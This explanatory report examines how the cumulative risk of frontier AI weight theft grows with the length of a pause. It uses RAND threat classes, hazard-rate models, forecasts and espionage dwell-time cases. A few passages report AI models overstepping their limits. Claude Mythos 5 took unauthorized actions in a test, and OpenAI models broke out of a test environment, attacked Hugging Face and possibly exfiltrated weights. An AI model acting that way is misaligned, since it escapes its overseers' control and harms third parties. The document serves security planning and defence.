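# How the risk of AI model weight theft grows with the length of a pause

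## Model weights, the attackers who want them, and the kinds of pause

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. Companies that build the most powerful models usually keep the weights secret and sell access to the running system. If such a company pauses, or a government makes it pause, a finished model may stay unreleased on the company's servers for weeks or years, and someone may copy the weights at any point during that time. Because a thief needs to succeed only once, a longer pause carries a higher total risk of theft if other conditions stay the same. Over several years they rarely do, since intruders become more capable, employees leave, and defenses improve or decay.

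The public record contains no confirmed theft of this kind, so any numerical estimate of the risk has to rely on modeling, comparable espionage cases and expert judgment.

### What a thief gets

The weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time) fill terabytes of storage and are the product of the developer's spending on chips, data and research. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs but must still pay to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments, about four to every three words). The thief must also know the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of calculations that uses the weights. RAND considers the architecture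 harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from them. These figures are for models that were surpassed long ago, but they give a sense of how much more it costs to train a model than to run it.

Copying leaves the original weights in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. A developer that serves a model over the internet can close an abusive account, add a filter or withdraw the model, but none of these measures affects a stolen copy on someone else's machines. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that a thief could remove the model's safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale, and that a theft by a major adversary could erase what may be years of technological advantage.

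Distillation is different from weight theft, although news reports sometimes mention them together. A developer distills a stronger model by training its own model on the stronger one's answers. In September 2026 three US agencies warned that six China-based companies had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation produces an imitation and requires access to the stronger model's answers, so a company that keeps a model entirely in house closes this route to outsiders. A determined rival would then have to steal either the weights or the research ideas behind them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, treat the ideas as harder to protect. Ideas spread through documents, conversations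 and people's memories, while weights can be kept on a few guarded servers.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

Whether those guards are enough depends on the attacker. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint both scales.

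| Class | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget, up to | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1: likely stops them |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million | SL3: likely stops them |
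| OC4 | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | 100 | A year | $10 million | SL4: likely stops most |
| OC5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly stop most |

Insiders, people who have or have had authorized access, fit the third row awkwardly. A disgruntled researcher doesn't have a team of ten or a million dollars, but already has access. RAND grouped insiders with the syndicates because defending robustly against either takes a comparable investment.

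The claims in the last column are weaker for the higher security levels, which matter most for a long pause. RAND expects an SL1 system to "likely" defeat amateurs, but says of SL5 only that someone could plausibly claim it defeats most top-priority state operations. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) hope to put SL5 within developers' reach by 2028 or 2029. The 32 experts RAND interviewed also agreed much more about what attackers in OC1 to OC3 can do than about what those in OC4 and OC5 can do.

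These definitions already include time. An OC4 operation takes about 100 person-years of work, and an OC5 operation takes at least 2,000 if "years" in its definition means two or more. These figures measure effort, and the work can begin before training ends, so a model held for six weeks is not necessarily safe from an attacker who needs a year. An intelligence agency can start targeting a developer long before the model it wants exists. It also reuses tools and access from earlier operations, which is why RAND warns that one more attack costs a state far less than building the capability did. The OC5 definition includes infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades.

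The number of attempts matters as well as the length of the pause. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Its feasibility scores are for a single operation, and it notes that many attempts raise the chance of at least one success. Converting a security level into a hazard rate, the chance of theft in the next month given that none has happened yet, therefore also requires knowing how often attackers of each class try.

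Public evidence on that is thin. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, argues that the incentives to steal internal models are strong and that Chinese hackers increasingly have the means. It cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that China-related activity rose 150% in 2024, along with breaches at Microsoft, the State Department and US telecommunications companies. This is decent evidence of capability, but it gives little indication of how many of those operations, if any, targeted model weights.

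### Pausing training, release or internal use

People use the word "pause" for quite different decisions. A developer can stop training. It can finish a model and withhold it from customers, or limit what its own staff do with the model. A delay before training creates no new weights to steal, while a hold after training does. (A hold is the period during which a developer keeps a trained frontier model and does not release it.)

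The pauses of summer 2026 fall somewhere in between. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some model work in August after finding that its upcoming model Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, reports that OpenAI's training pause lasted two weeks and that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's pause covered only some training environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), and the company used the time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its test environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams.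 When a developer interrupts training partway, a partly trained copy normally stays in storage. That copy has some value to a thief, though presumably less than a finished model.

Anthropic's next set of measures separates the types more cleanly. On November 30 its chief executive published Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that proposes legislation and describes what the company has done on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists three steps that bear on theft:

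- Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first and most compute-hungry stage of training.)
- It paused some model launches.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into more capable successors.

The launch pause and the 14-day wait both leave finished weights on Anthropic's servers. The training delay adds no finished weights, though older models still need guarding. Amodei's main reasons for the delay were to improve the next model's alignment and the security of its weights. Doing this work before training is sensible because thieves cannot use a security hole against the new model if the company closes it before pretraining.

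A model's weights remain worth stealing after a company releases it through an online service, because they stay on the company's servers. Only publishing the weights makes theft pointless. In one respect, a hold even makes the weights easier to protect. RAND notes that a model must be constantly online to serve customers, which limits how far a developer can isolate it. A model without customers is free of that constraint. The special danger of a hold is that theft defeats its purpose, which is to keep the model's abilities out of other hands.

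### Who else stops, and for how long

Anthropic's measures are unilateral, meaning that one developer or country waits while rivals carry on. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. With gaps that small, holding a model back unilaterally can keep its capabilities out of the world for only about a year, since somebody else will probably have built a comparable model by then. In a coordinated pause, rival developers or countries stop together. A held model can then stay near the frontier for years, and a party that steals it could use it to leave the agreement in secret.

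People disagree about how long a pause should last. Amodei wants to slow AI development down, but considers stopping or pausing it infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026) replied a day later for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown, that the US lead over China is nowhere near that long, and that an international deal is therefore probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate from there. Lifland points to Plan A of the AI 2040 project as one possible deal, which would delay superintelligence until 2040.

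Real and proposed pauses vary in length by a factor of more than 100. The last column below gives the longest operation on RAND's scale that would fit within each pause if the attacker started on the first day.

| Length | Measure | What stops | New finished weights to guard? | Longest RAND operation that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic's wait | Use of a new frontier model for capabilities research | Yes | OC1 |
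| At least 6 weeks | Anthropic's training delay, from November 2026 | Pretraining of the next model | No | OC2 |
| 60 to 90 days | Waiting period that Amodei proposes for legislation | Use of a much more capable model to improve future ones | Yes | OC2, perhaps a quick OC3 |
| 2 years | A long hold (hypothetical) | Release | Yes | OC4, perhaps OC5 |
| About 13 years | AI 2040's Plan A | Arrival of superintelligence before 2040 | Depends on what developers have trained and may still train | OC5, several times over |

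A two-year hold is about 52 times as long as Anthropic's wait. The 13-year slowdown in AI 2040 is not strictly comparable, since it does not require anyone to hold one particular model for all 13 years. But somebody has to guard any dangerous models that exist when the slowdown begins or that developers train during it.

Calendar length is also a poor guide to how much a measure slows AI down. Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's modeled effects, all of them medians with wide uncertainty:

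- The six-week training delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. Research continues in the meantime, and Lifland suspects that the model understates the delay slightly.
- The 14-day wait, if developers applied it throughout the period of rapid AI progress, would set back the full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4.
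- The 60 to 90 day period would set back the same milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months. This generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

On these numbers, the measure that slows progress least also gives thieves nothing new to steal. The waiting periods slow progress more, but they do it by keeping finished weights in storage. Security teams need to plan for holds of weeks or months if Amodei is right about what is feasible, but someone will be protecting very powerful weights for a decade or more if Lifland is right about what is necessary.

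### The public record of theft

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have become public in the year since. Amodei writes that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one caused Anthropic's training delay.

RAND, on the other hand, counts one definite and one debatable case in which a model among the best of its day leaked and the files could not be recovered. The leaks involved a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. The two findings are compatible, because in both cases the files got out through people to whom the company had supplied them, not through a break-in. The lack of known break-ins offers little reassurance, though, because many of the national security experts RAND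 interviewed said that the public never learned of the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about.

It is hard to tell from developers' own documents how well they protect their weights today. Bengio and colleagues note that security commitments vary by developer. Some are conditional. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published safety policies, quotes one company's promise to adopt measures from RAND's study if and when its models prove proficient at certain dangerous tasks. Those measures should make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states. The reviewers gave that policy zero percent for quantified security thresholds. The pledge does not show which of RAND's five levels the company meets now. Amodei was more direct about current security, though he gave no number. He wrote that the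 next generation of models called for a higher standard of security than Anthropic had when it decided on the delay.

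## From a monthly risk to a cumulative probability

No developer has published its monthly risk of theft, and probably none knows it. But anyone can assume a monthly risk and calculate the cumulative probability of theft over a pause. The calculation also shows which facts about attackers and defenders would change that probability most.

### Adding up the months

Suppose the hazard rate is 1% a month. The chance that nobody steals the weights in the first month is then 99%. Two months without theft requires no theft in either month, so the chance is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. For 24 months it is 0.99²⁴, or about 78.6%. The remaining 21.4% is the cumulative theft probability, the chance that somebody has stolen the weights at least once by then.

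A thief can strike at any moment, and allowing for that gives a formula that is easier to handle. With h for the hazard rate (0.01 for 1%) and T for the number of months, the cumulative theft probability is

1 − exp(−hT)

where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. For 1% over 24 months, hT is 0.24 and the result is 21.3%, almost the same as before. The hazard rates in this table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

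| Hazard rate per month | 1.5 months | 6 months | 24 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 3.0% | 11.3% | 25.9% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 5.8% | 21.3% | 45.1% |
| 3% | 4.4% | 16.5% | 51.3% | 83.5% |

For short holds, the formula gives nearly the same result as multiplying the monthly risk by the number of months. For longer holds, it gives a lower probability. Sixty months is 40 times as long as six weeks, but the risk is about 35 times as high in the top row and only 19 times as high in the bottom row. The growth slows because the formula counts only the first theft. If one thief takes the weights in month 10, a second theft in month 50 doesn't change the figure, though it may well make the world more dangerous.

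When the hazard changes from month to month, the sum of the monthly hazards replaces hT. If a developer's hazard is 2% a month for one year and 0.5% a month for the next, the sum is 0.30 and the probability of theft over the 24 months is 25.9%. Reversing the two years leaves the 24-month probability unchanged but lowers the 12-month probability from 21.3% to 5.8%, so the order matters if the pause might end early.

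### Splitting the hazard by route

A single hazard rate combines the different ways a theft could happen. Hackers might break in over the network, an insider might copy the files, or an attacker might tamper with equipment or software that the developer buys (a supply chain attack). The hazard from each route is the number of attempts per month times the chance that one attempt succeeds. These inputs are invented too, and the hazards they produce add up to the 1% a month used above.

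| Route | Serious attempts per month | Chance that one succeeds | Hazard rate per month | Theft by this route within 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | 2 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| Insider | 0.05 (one every 20 months) | 10% | 0.5% | 11.3% |
| Supply chain | 0.02 (one every 50 months) | 5% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Any of them | | | 1.0% | 21.3% |

The hazards add because the weights stay safe only if every route fails. The chance of that is the product of each route's chance of failing, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents: exp(−0.004T) × exp(−0.005T) × exp(−0.001T) = exp(−0.01T). Adding the probabilities in the last column gives 22.9%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts futures in which the weights are stolen by two routes.

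Improving a single defense therefore soon stops helping. If this developer blocked every network intrusion, its risk of theft would fall to 0.6% a month, or 13.4% over 24 months. Insiders would account for most of the remaining risk, although they make only one attempt for every 40 by hackers.

The chance of success depends heavily on whether the defender detects the attempt. *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024) presents a statistical model that CNA, an American defense research organization, developed and checked against real-world data. The model suggests that a successful intruder must be several orders of magnitude better at avoiding detection than the defender is at detecting intruders. The number of attempts is harder to estimate, because developers rarely publish the attacks they stop and don't know about the ones they miss.

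Adding hazards also assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts often succeed or fail for a shared reason. If 24 independent attempts each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 21.4%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the system has a hidden flaw, that each attempt has a 10% chance of success if the flaw exists, and that none works otherwise. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance of at least one theft falls to 9.2%. The developer is more likely to keep its weights safe, but because the expected number of thefts hasn't changed, a developer that does lose them will probably lose them to more than one attacker.

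Other kinds of dependence raise the risk. An intruder who fails may still leave with a map of the network, which makes the next attempt easier. Attackers can also combine routes, as when an employee gives outside hackers a password. That attack doesn't fit properly in either the insider row or the network row, so an analyst would have to give it its own row.

The list of routes may be incomplete. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). The models had broken out of a testing environment (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). A model that can do this might also copy its own weights to an outside server without a human thief. In September, 14 forecasters on the forecasting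 site Metaculus gave a 7% chance that someone would confirm by the end of the year that the models in this incident had copied out any of OpenAI's weights. That chance is low, but a couple of years earlier few people would have thought to include this route at all.

### When nobody knows the hazard

So far the hazard has been a known number. Suppose instead that a developer's hazard is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5% a month. The 24-month theft probability is 11% at the lower hazard and 70% at the higher one, so the overall probability is the average of the two, about 41%. Putting the average hazard, 2.75%, into the formula gives 48%, which is too high.

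The shortcut overstates the risk of long holds because the cumulative probability of theft levels off over time. At 5% a month, the weights will probably be stolen within two years, and further months at that rate add little to the probability. The error grows with the length of the hold. Both methods give 4.0% for six weeks, but for 60 months the shortcut gives 81% and the correct method gives 60%.

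Each month without a theft is also evidence that the hazard is low. The chance of going two years without a theft is 89% if the monthly hazard is 0.5%, and about 30% if it is 5%. Two years without a theft therefore raise the probability of the lower hazard from 50% to 75%, and the developer's best estimate of its hazard drops from 2.75% to about 1.6% a month. The estimate falls even if security has not improved, because the developer has learned that its hazard was probably the lower one from the start.

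This reasoning works only if the developer would notice a theft. If it would never notice one, two years without a detected theft are equally likely under either hazard, so the odds stay even and there is still a 41% chance that someone already has the weights. If it would notice half of all thefts, the probability of the lower hazard rises only to 59%, and the chance that a theft has already happened is about 25%.

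The figure of one half is in line with one small poll. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, reports that ten participants in a security workshop gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would learn of a state's theft of frontier weights within a month. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarized a discussion in which participants worried that many labs still protect themselves more like universities or startups and are vulnerable to "undetected compromise". So for now, a developer can learn rather little from months in which it detects no theft.

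### Where a number could come from

The record of past thefts contains no confirmed break-in, but the rule of three still gives an upper limit on the theft rate. If thefts happen at a rate of r per year for each developer, the chance of seeing none in N developer-years is exp(−rN), where one developer-year is one company guarding its models for a year. That chance drops to 5% when rN is about 3, so the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a record of no thefts is about 3/N.

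Suppose five leading developers have each guarded frontier weights for three years, making 15 developer-years. The upper limit on the risk is then 3/15, or about 20% a year, which is 1.7% a month. At that rate, the chance of theft during a two-year hold would be 33%. The lower limit is zero, so the record is compatible with any two-year risk from almost none to one in three.

The record of 15 developer-years without a theft counts somewhat against the bottom row of the first table. At 3% a month, that period should have produced about five thefts, and the chance of none is only 0.5%. The chance of none is 17% at 1% a month and 41% at 0.5%, so the record barely distinguishes those two rates. Lowering the upper limit to 0.5% a month would take 50 developer-years without a theft.

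These estimates again assume that all thefts become known. If only half do, the upper limit doubles to 40% a year. The limit also depends on which incidents count as theft. The distillation campaigns that eSecurity Planet reported do not count, because no weights left the developers' servers. Counting the one definite leak of a leading model that RAND identified would raise the limit to about 32% a year, and adding RAND's debatable case would raise it to 42%. Leaving both out seems reasonable for a hold, since those files leaked through outside recipients, and a company that withholds a model need not share it with outsiders.

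A more serious weakness is that most of the 15 years were spent guarding models much less capable than today's, which a foreign intelligence agency had less reason to want. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the theft rate for those models, but not for a model that a government has judged too dangerous to release.

Security standards mostly describe protection in words, but Dean's version of RAND's levels gives a number. A developer reaches a given level if it has a 95% chance of withstanding an attacker of the matching class who tries to steal its weights in under two months. If such attempts follow one another without a break, a 5% failure rate every two months works out at 2.6% a month. A developer that exactly met the standard would then have a 46% chance of losing its weights over 24 months and a 79% chance over 60 months. Dean chose the 95% as a definition and did not measure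 it, and a developer might comfortably exceed it.

The remaining evidence is expert opinion. At an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, the organizers asked participants whether a state actor "will most likely steal" frontier weights from a US company before 2030. Of the 27 who answered, 21 agreed, 4 were neutral and 2 disagreed. Dean describes this as a strong consensus. But the 78% is the share of respondents who agreed, not the probability of theft. People who attend such a workshop are also likely to take the threat more seriously than most.

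If agreeing means thinking a theft more likely than not, the 21 put the probability at 50% or more over about 61 months, which implies a hazard of roughly 1.1% a month or more for all US frontier companies together. Split evenly among five companies, that is about 0.2% a month each, lower than any row in the first table. So an alarming forecast for the industry is compatible with a fairly modest risk for one company. But an even split is doubtful, because a spy agency would probably concentrate on the company with the best model, and during a pause everyone may know which company that is.

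Prediction markets have covered narrower questions. In May 2026, traders using play money on Manifold gave a 41% chance that Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose before 2027 that hackers had stolen its weights. The question resolves yes only if hackers steal the weights and the company both detects the theft and discloses it. Two automated traders that bet on no estimated 18% and about 25%, partly because companies have strong reasons not to disclose a theft.

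The market price was probably too high. A 41% chance over the seven months then remaining implies 7.5% a month for the four companies together. At that rate, the chance of no announcement in the market's first two and a half years was only about one in ten, yet there was none. The 18% estimate implies about 0.7% a month per company and covers only thefts that companies announce. The companies appear to have announced none since May.

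In December 2025, an even thinner market on Manifold gave a 50% chance that a government, a company or a major news investigation would publicly blame Russian actors before 2030 for stealing a frontier developer's weights. A 50% price from three traders provides almost no information. The theft of a partly trained model counts if training was at least 70% complete, but a theft that stayed completely hidden would count as a no.

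The poll and the public record are both consistent with a risk of theft below about 2% a month for a single developer, provided that most thefts come to light. Neither gives a useful lower limit. Over two years, the cumulative risk could therefore be anywhere from negligible to nearly 40%.

### Models of intruders and defenders

Security researchers have tried to build such estimates from the mechanics of an attack. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, asked how long an attacker needs to gain some level of control over one component of a computer system. They were studying industrial control systems, and they divided the attacker's work into three processes:

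- **A ready-made attack works.** The attacker already has a tool for one of the component's known flaws. The chance of this is 1 − exp(−vm/k), where v is the number of flaws in the component, m the number of tools the attacker has and k the total number of known flaws, then 9,447. The break-in takes a day on average.
- **The attacker has to find or write a tool for a known flaw.** Each try takes 5.8 days on average, and less skilled attackers need more tries.
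- **No known flaw is usable.** The attacker waits for a new one or looks for one. New flaws appear at a constant rate, about one a month per component.

The last process has the same mathematical form as the constant hazard used above. Earlier research on operating systems gave this form some support, since it could not reject the hypothesis that people discover flaws at a constant rate. The formula gives an average time of about 21 days for an expert and about 193 days for a novice, who can use only 15% of new flaws. A system with no known flaws is therefore still at risk, as McQueen and colleagues point out. The first two processes do not have a constant hazard. The most likely time of success is within the first day for a ready-made attack, and after about three days when the attacker's first try at finding or writing a tool works.

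Their case study also shows why the weakest route matters. Engineers removed 86% of the flaws in a control system, but only 42% of those in the component that the easiest attack went through. The time needed to compromise that component rose by just 13% to 30%, depending on the attacker's skill.

Putting 21 days into the hazard formula for model weights would be a mistake, because the figure describes control of one visible component, while a weight thief may have to pass through several and then move terabytes of data unnoticed. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2006), in *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System*, dealt with multiple components by drawing an attack as a graph whose nodes are its stages. The inputs are also two decades old, and McQueen and colleagues admitted that they had not validated some of their assumptions. A later revision,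 *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation*, was meant to correct mathematical and methodological shortcomings in the original. For weight theft, the useful part is mainly the model's structure, in which flaws keep appearing and a skilled attacker can use more of them.

In McQueen's model, the defender does nothing during the attack. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012) models both sides as players in a game over a resource such as a password or a server. Either player can seize the resource at any moment, but neither sees the other's moves, and a player learns who was in control only by moving. Each move lowers the player's score, so each tries to hold the resource for as much of the time as possible with few moves.

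The best schedule for the defender depends on what the attacker can learn. Against an attacker who gets no feedback, evenly spaced moves work better than randomly spaced ones at the same average rate. But an attacker who discovers when the defender last moved can strike right after the next regular move and keep control for most of the interval. If the defender instead draws the waiting times from an exponential distribution, knowing when the last move happened doesn't help the attacker predict the next one. Van Dijk and colleagues also found that a defender who moves fast enough can make the attacker give up, though this is worthwhile only if the defender's moves take far fewer resources than the attacker's.

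FlipIt is intended for attackers who want lasting control, "as opposed to achieving a one-time mission". Copying weights is a one-time mission, since the attacker keeps the copy even if the developer takes back the server by reinstalling it. The game therefore fits the struggle over access before the theft better than the theft itself.

Suppose an intruder needs 25 undisturbed days to reach and copy the weights, and the developer removes all intruders every 30 days by rebuilding servers and replacing passwords. An intruder who arrives at a random point in this fixed schedule has a 17% chance of getting 25 clear days. One who knows the schedule can arrive just after a reset and be certain of getting them. If the developer instead resets at random times that average 30 days apart, either intruder has a 43% chance. These results agree with FlipIt, but shortening the interval changes the comparison.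 Resets exactly every 15 days never leave an intruder 25 clear days, while random resets averaging 15 days apart still leave a 19% chance. For a one-time theft, a regular schedule is therefore better than a random one if the developer can keep the interval shorter than the time the thief needs. This assumes that each reset removes every intruder, which is a strong assumption when the intruder is a state.

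Real developers also have many systems to defend, so *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extended the game to several resources. The extended game is still a way to compare defensive schedules, and it does not supply a monthly hazard for any actual company.

### Attackers who choose their moment

One might object to using a hazard rate because an intelligence agency doesn't steal models at random. It plans, waits and reacts to what the defender does. McQueen and colleagues similarly thought that the assumptions of a common class of random models did not necessarily hold for an intelligent adversary.

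Part of the objection is mistaken, because a hazard rate can describe the defender's uncertainty even if the attacker has planned every detail in advance. If a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a spy is already in place and will copy the weights within the next two years, then 20% is a valid cumulative probability, whether or not the spy chooses the timing at random.

A constant hazard can give the right total probability but the wrong timing. Suppose the developer learned that any such spy would act in month 12. The probability of theft would be zero for the first 11 months and then jump to 20%. A constant hazard that reaches the same 20% after two years would put the risk at 5.4% after six months, when it is actually zero. A planner who used it would overstate the danger of a short pause and miss the jump in month 12.

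University of Michigan researchers have modeled how an attacker might pick that month. Their model, described in ITPro's *Researchers create cyber attack strike time formula*, uses two probabilities. Stealth is the chance that a method of attack will still be available after the attacker uses it, and persistence is the chance that it will remain usable if the attacker waits. An attacker with a persistent method can wait until the stakes are higher, but one whose method may soon stop working has to act quickly. A flaw with a 90% chance of surviving each month, for example, has only a 28% chance of lasting a year. Waiting a year to use it makes sense only if the weights will then be worth at least three and a half times as much. Finding and fixing flaws quickly may therefore prevent some thefts but make others happen sooner.

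Strategic attackers also shift between routes. In the table of routes above, blocking all network intrusions cut the hazard from 1.0% to 0.6% a month. But an agency blocked from the network may spend the money on recruiting insiders instead. If insider attempts rose from one every 20 months to one every 12 or 13, the total would rise back to 0.9%. Subtracting one row of the table therefore tends to overestimate the benefit of a security measure.

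A longer hold can also raise the monthly hazard. When a developer announces a six-week hold, an agency without existing access has little reason to start an operation. A five-year hold gives the agency time to recruit people and gives its managers a reason to fund the attempt. If the monthly hazard is 0.5% during the short hold but extra effort by attackers raises it to 1% during the long one, the five-year theft probability is 45%, rather than the 26% in the 0.5% row. The difference is smaller if attackers were already targeting the developer before the announcement, as the most capable states may well have been.

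## How long intruders stay inside networks before they are found

An attacker who wants to choose the month of a theft usually has to be inside the developer's network beforehand. How long the attacker can wait there depends on how quickly the defender finds intruders. Security firms track this as dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's entry and discovery.

Dwell time can be longer or shorter than the time needed to steal the weights. A thief has to enter the network, find the servers that hold the weights, get permission to read them and copy terabytes of data to an outside machine. The theft succeeds if the copying finishes before the developer notices and reacts. Some intruders finish early and stay for years afterwards, while others lose access partway through the copying.

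Suppose a thief needs 60 days after entry to find and copy the weights, and the developer has the same chance of noticing the intrusion on each of those days. If the median dwell time is 14 days, only 5% of such thieves go unnoticed long enough, compared with 71% if the median is 122 days. Both medians come from the same annual report, and they differ mostly because they cover different groups of intruders.

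### Mandiant's figures for 2025

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the targeted attacks that the Google-owned security firm investigated in 2025. Across all these attacks, intruders stayed a median of 14 days before they were found, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who use false identities to get hired. Some of these workers stayed undetected for over a year, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

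Defenders have improved a great deal since 2015. The overall median stay fell from 146 days that year to 10 by 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). The small rise since then comes largely from intrusions that lasted between a week and six months.

Intruders tended to stay longer when an outsider alerted the victim than when the victim found the evidence itself. In 52% of the 2025 cases the victim found the first evidence, and the median dwell time was about nine days. In 34% an outsider, such as a government agency, told the victim, and the median was 25 days, up from 11 in 2024. In the remaining 14% the attackers told the victim.

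*M-Trends 2026*, a summary by the head of Mandiant's consulting arm (Kutscher, 2026), describes a widening split between criminals who want quick results and spies who want to stay inside a network. The spies favor routers, remote-access gateways and similar devices because these often cannot run the software that companies use to detect intruders on laptops and servers.

### Espionage cases that lasted much longer

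The best-known espionage cases lasted well beyond even the 122-day median. In the table below, the BRICKSTORM entry comes from *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025). The Volt Typhoon entry comes from *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners. The Salt Typhoon details come from Cybersecurity Dive. The last three entries come from SolarWinds' own investigation, the Dutch newspaper NRC and the Wall Street Journal, in that order.

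| Case | Victims | How long the intruders stayed | How the case came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRICKSTORM | US law, software, outsourcing and technology companies | 393 days on average | Mandiant's investigations, from March 2025 |
| Volt Typhoon | US energy, water, transport and communications networks | At least 5 years in some networks | US agencies saw the signs while responding to incidents |
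| Salt Typhoon | At least nine US telecom companies | Up to 2 years for the whole campaign | CISA first spotted the group on federal networks |
| SolarWinds | A software supplier and, through its updates, its customers | At least 15 months at the supplier, to December 2020 | A customer, the security firm FireEye, investigated its own breach |
| NXP | A Dutch chipmaker | Over 2 years, from late 2017 to early 2020 | Investigators of a breach at an airline found a link to NXP |
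| Nortel | A Canadian maker of telecom equipment | Almost 10 years, from 2000 | An employee noticed odd downloads in 2004 |

These durations measure slightly different things. The BRICKSTORM figure is an average over many victims, the Salt Typhoon figure describes a campaign rather than one company's network, and the Volt Typhoon figure is the longest the agencies saw. The cases are also famous partly because they lasted so long, so they don't show how long a typical intrusion lasts.

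Of the recent cases, BRICKSTORM is probably the closest to weight theft. It is a backdoor, a program that lets intruders return whenever they like, and Yoder and colleagues attribute its use to hackers with suspected links to China. In several cases the intruders used employees' credentials to log in to a company's internal code store and download whole projects. Yoder and colleagues think some of the stolen data could help the group find new software flaws and reach the victims' customers.

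Investigators often could not tell how these intruders had got in, because the victims had deleted the logs from that period. Many companies keep logs for 90 days. In several cases the intruders had also removed the backdoor, and investigators found it only in old backups. After one victim had begun investigating, the intruders installed a new copy of the backdoor and set it to stay inactive until a date months later.

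That last episode, like Nortel's, shows that discovery does not necessarily end an intrusion. Nortel learned of its intruders in 2004 and changed the stolen passwords, but the hackers kept their access for about five more years. Dwell time covers only the period before discovery, so it can understate how long a thief has access.

Volt Typhoon, which the US government links to the Chinese state, is weaker evidence about theft. CISA and its partners concluded that the group wanted to be able to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis, and that its behavior did not fit traditional espionage. After obtaining working passwords, it did little except return to refresh them. In one network, it probably copied the password database from three central servers over four years. An intruder who stays mostly inactive for five years is much harder to notice than one who moves terabytes of data, but an agency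 that expected a valuable model to appear later would also stay inactive until then.

Volt Typhoon took data from at least one victim, the electricity and water department of Littleton, a town near Boston. According to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months*, the intruders were there from February 2023, and some of the data they took was about the layout and operation of the grid. The utility learned of them that November, when the FBI phoned.

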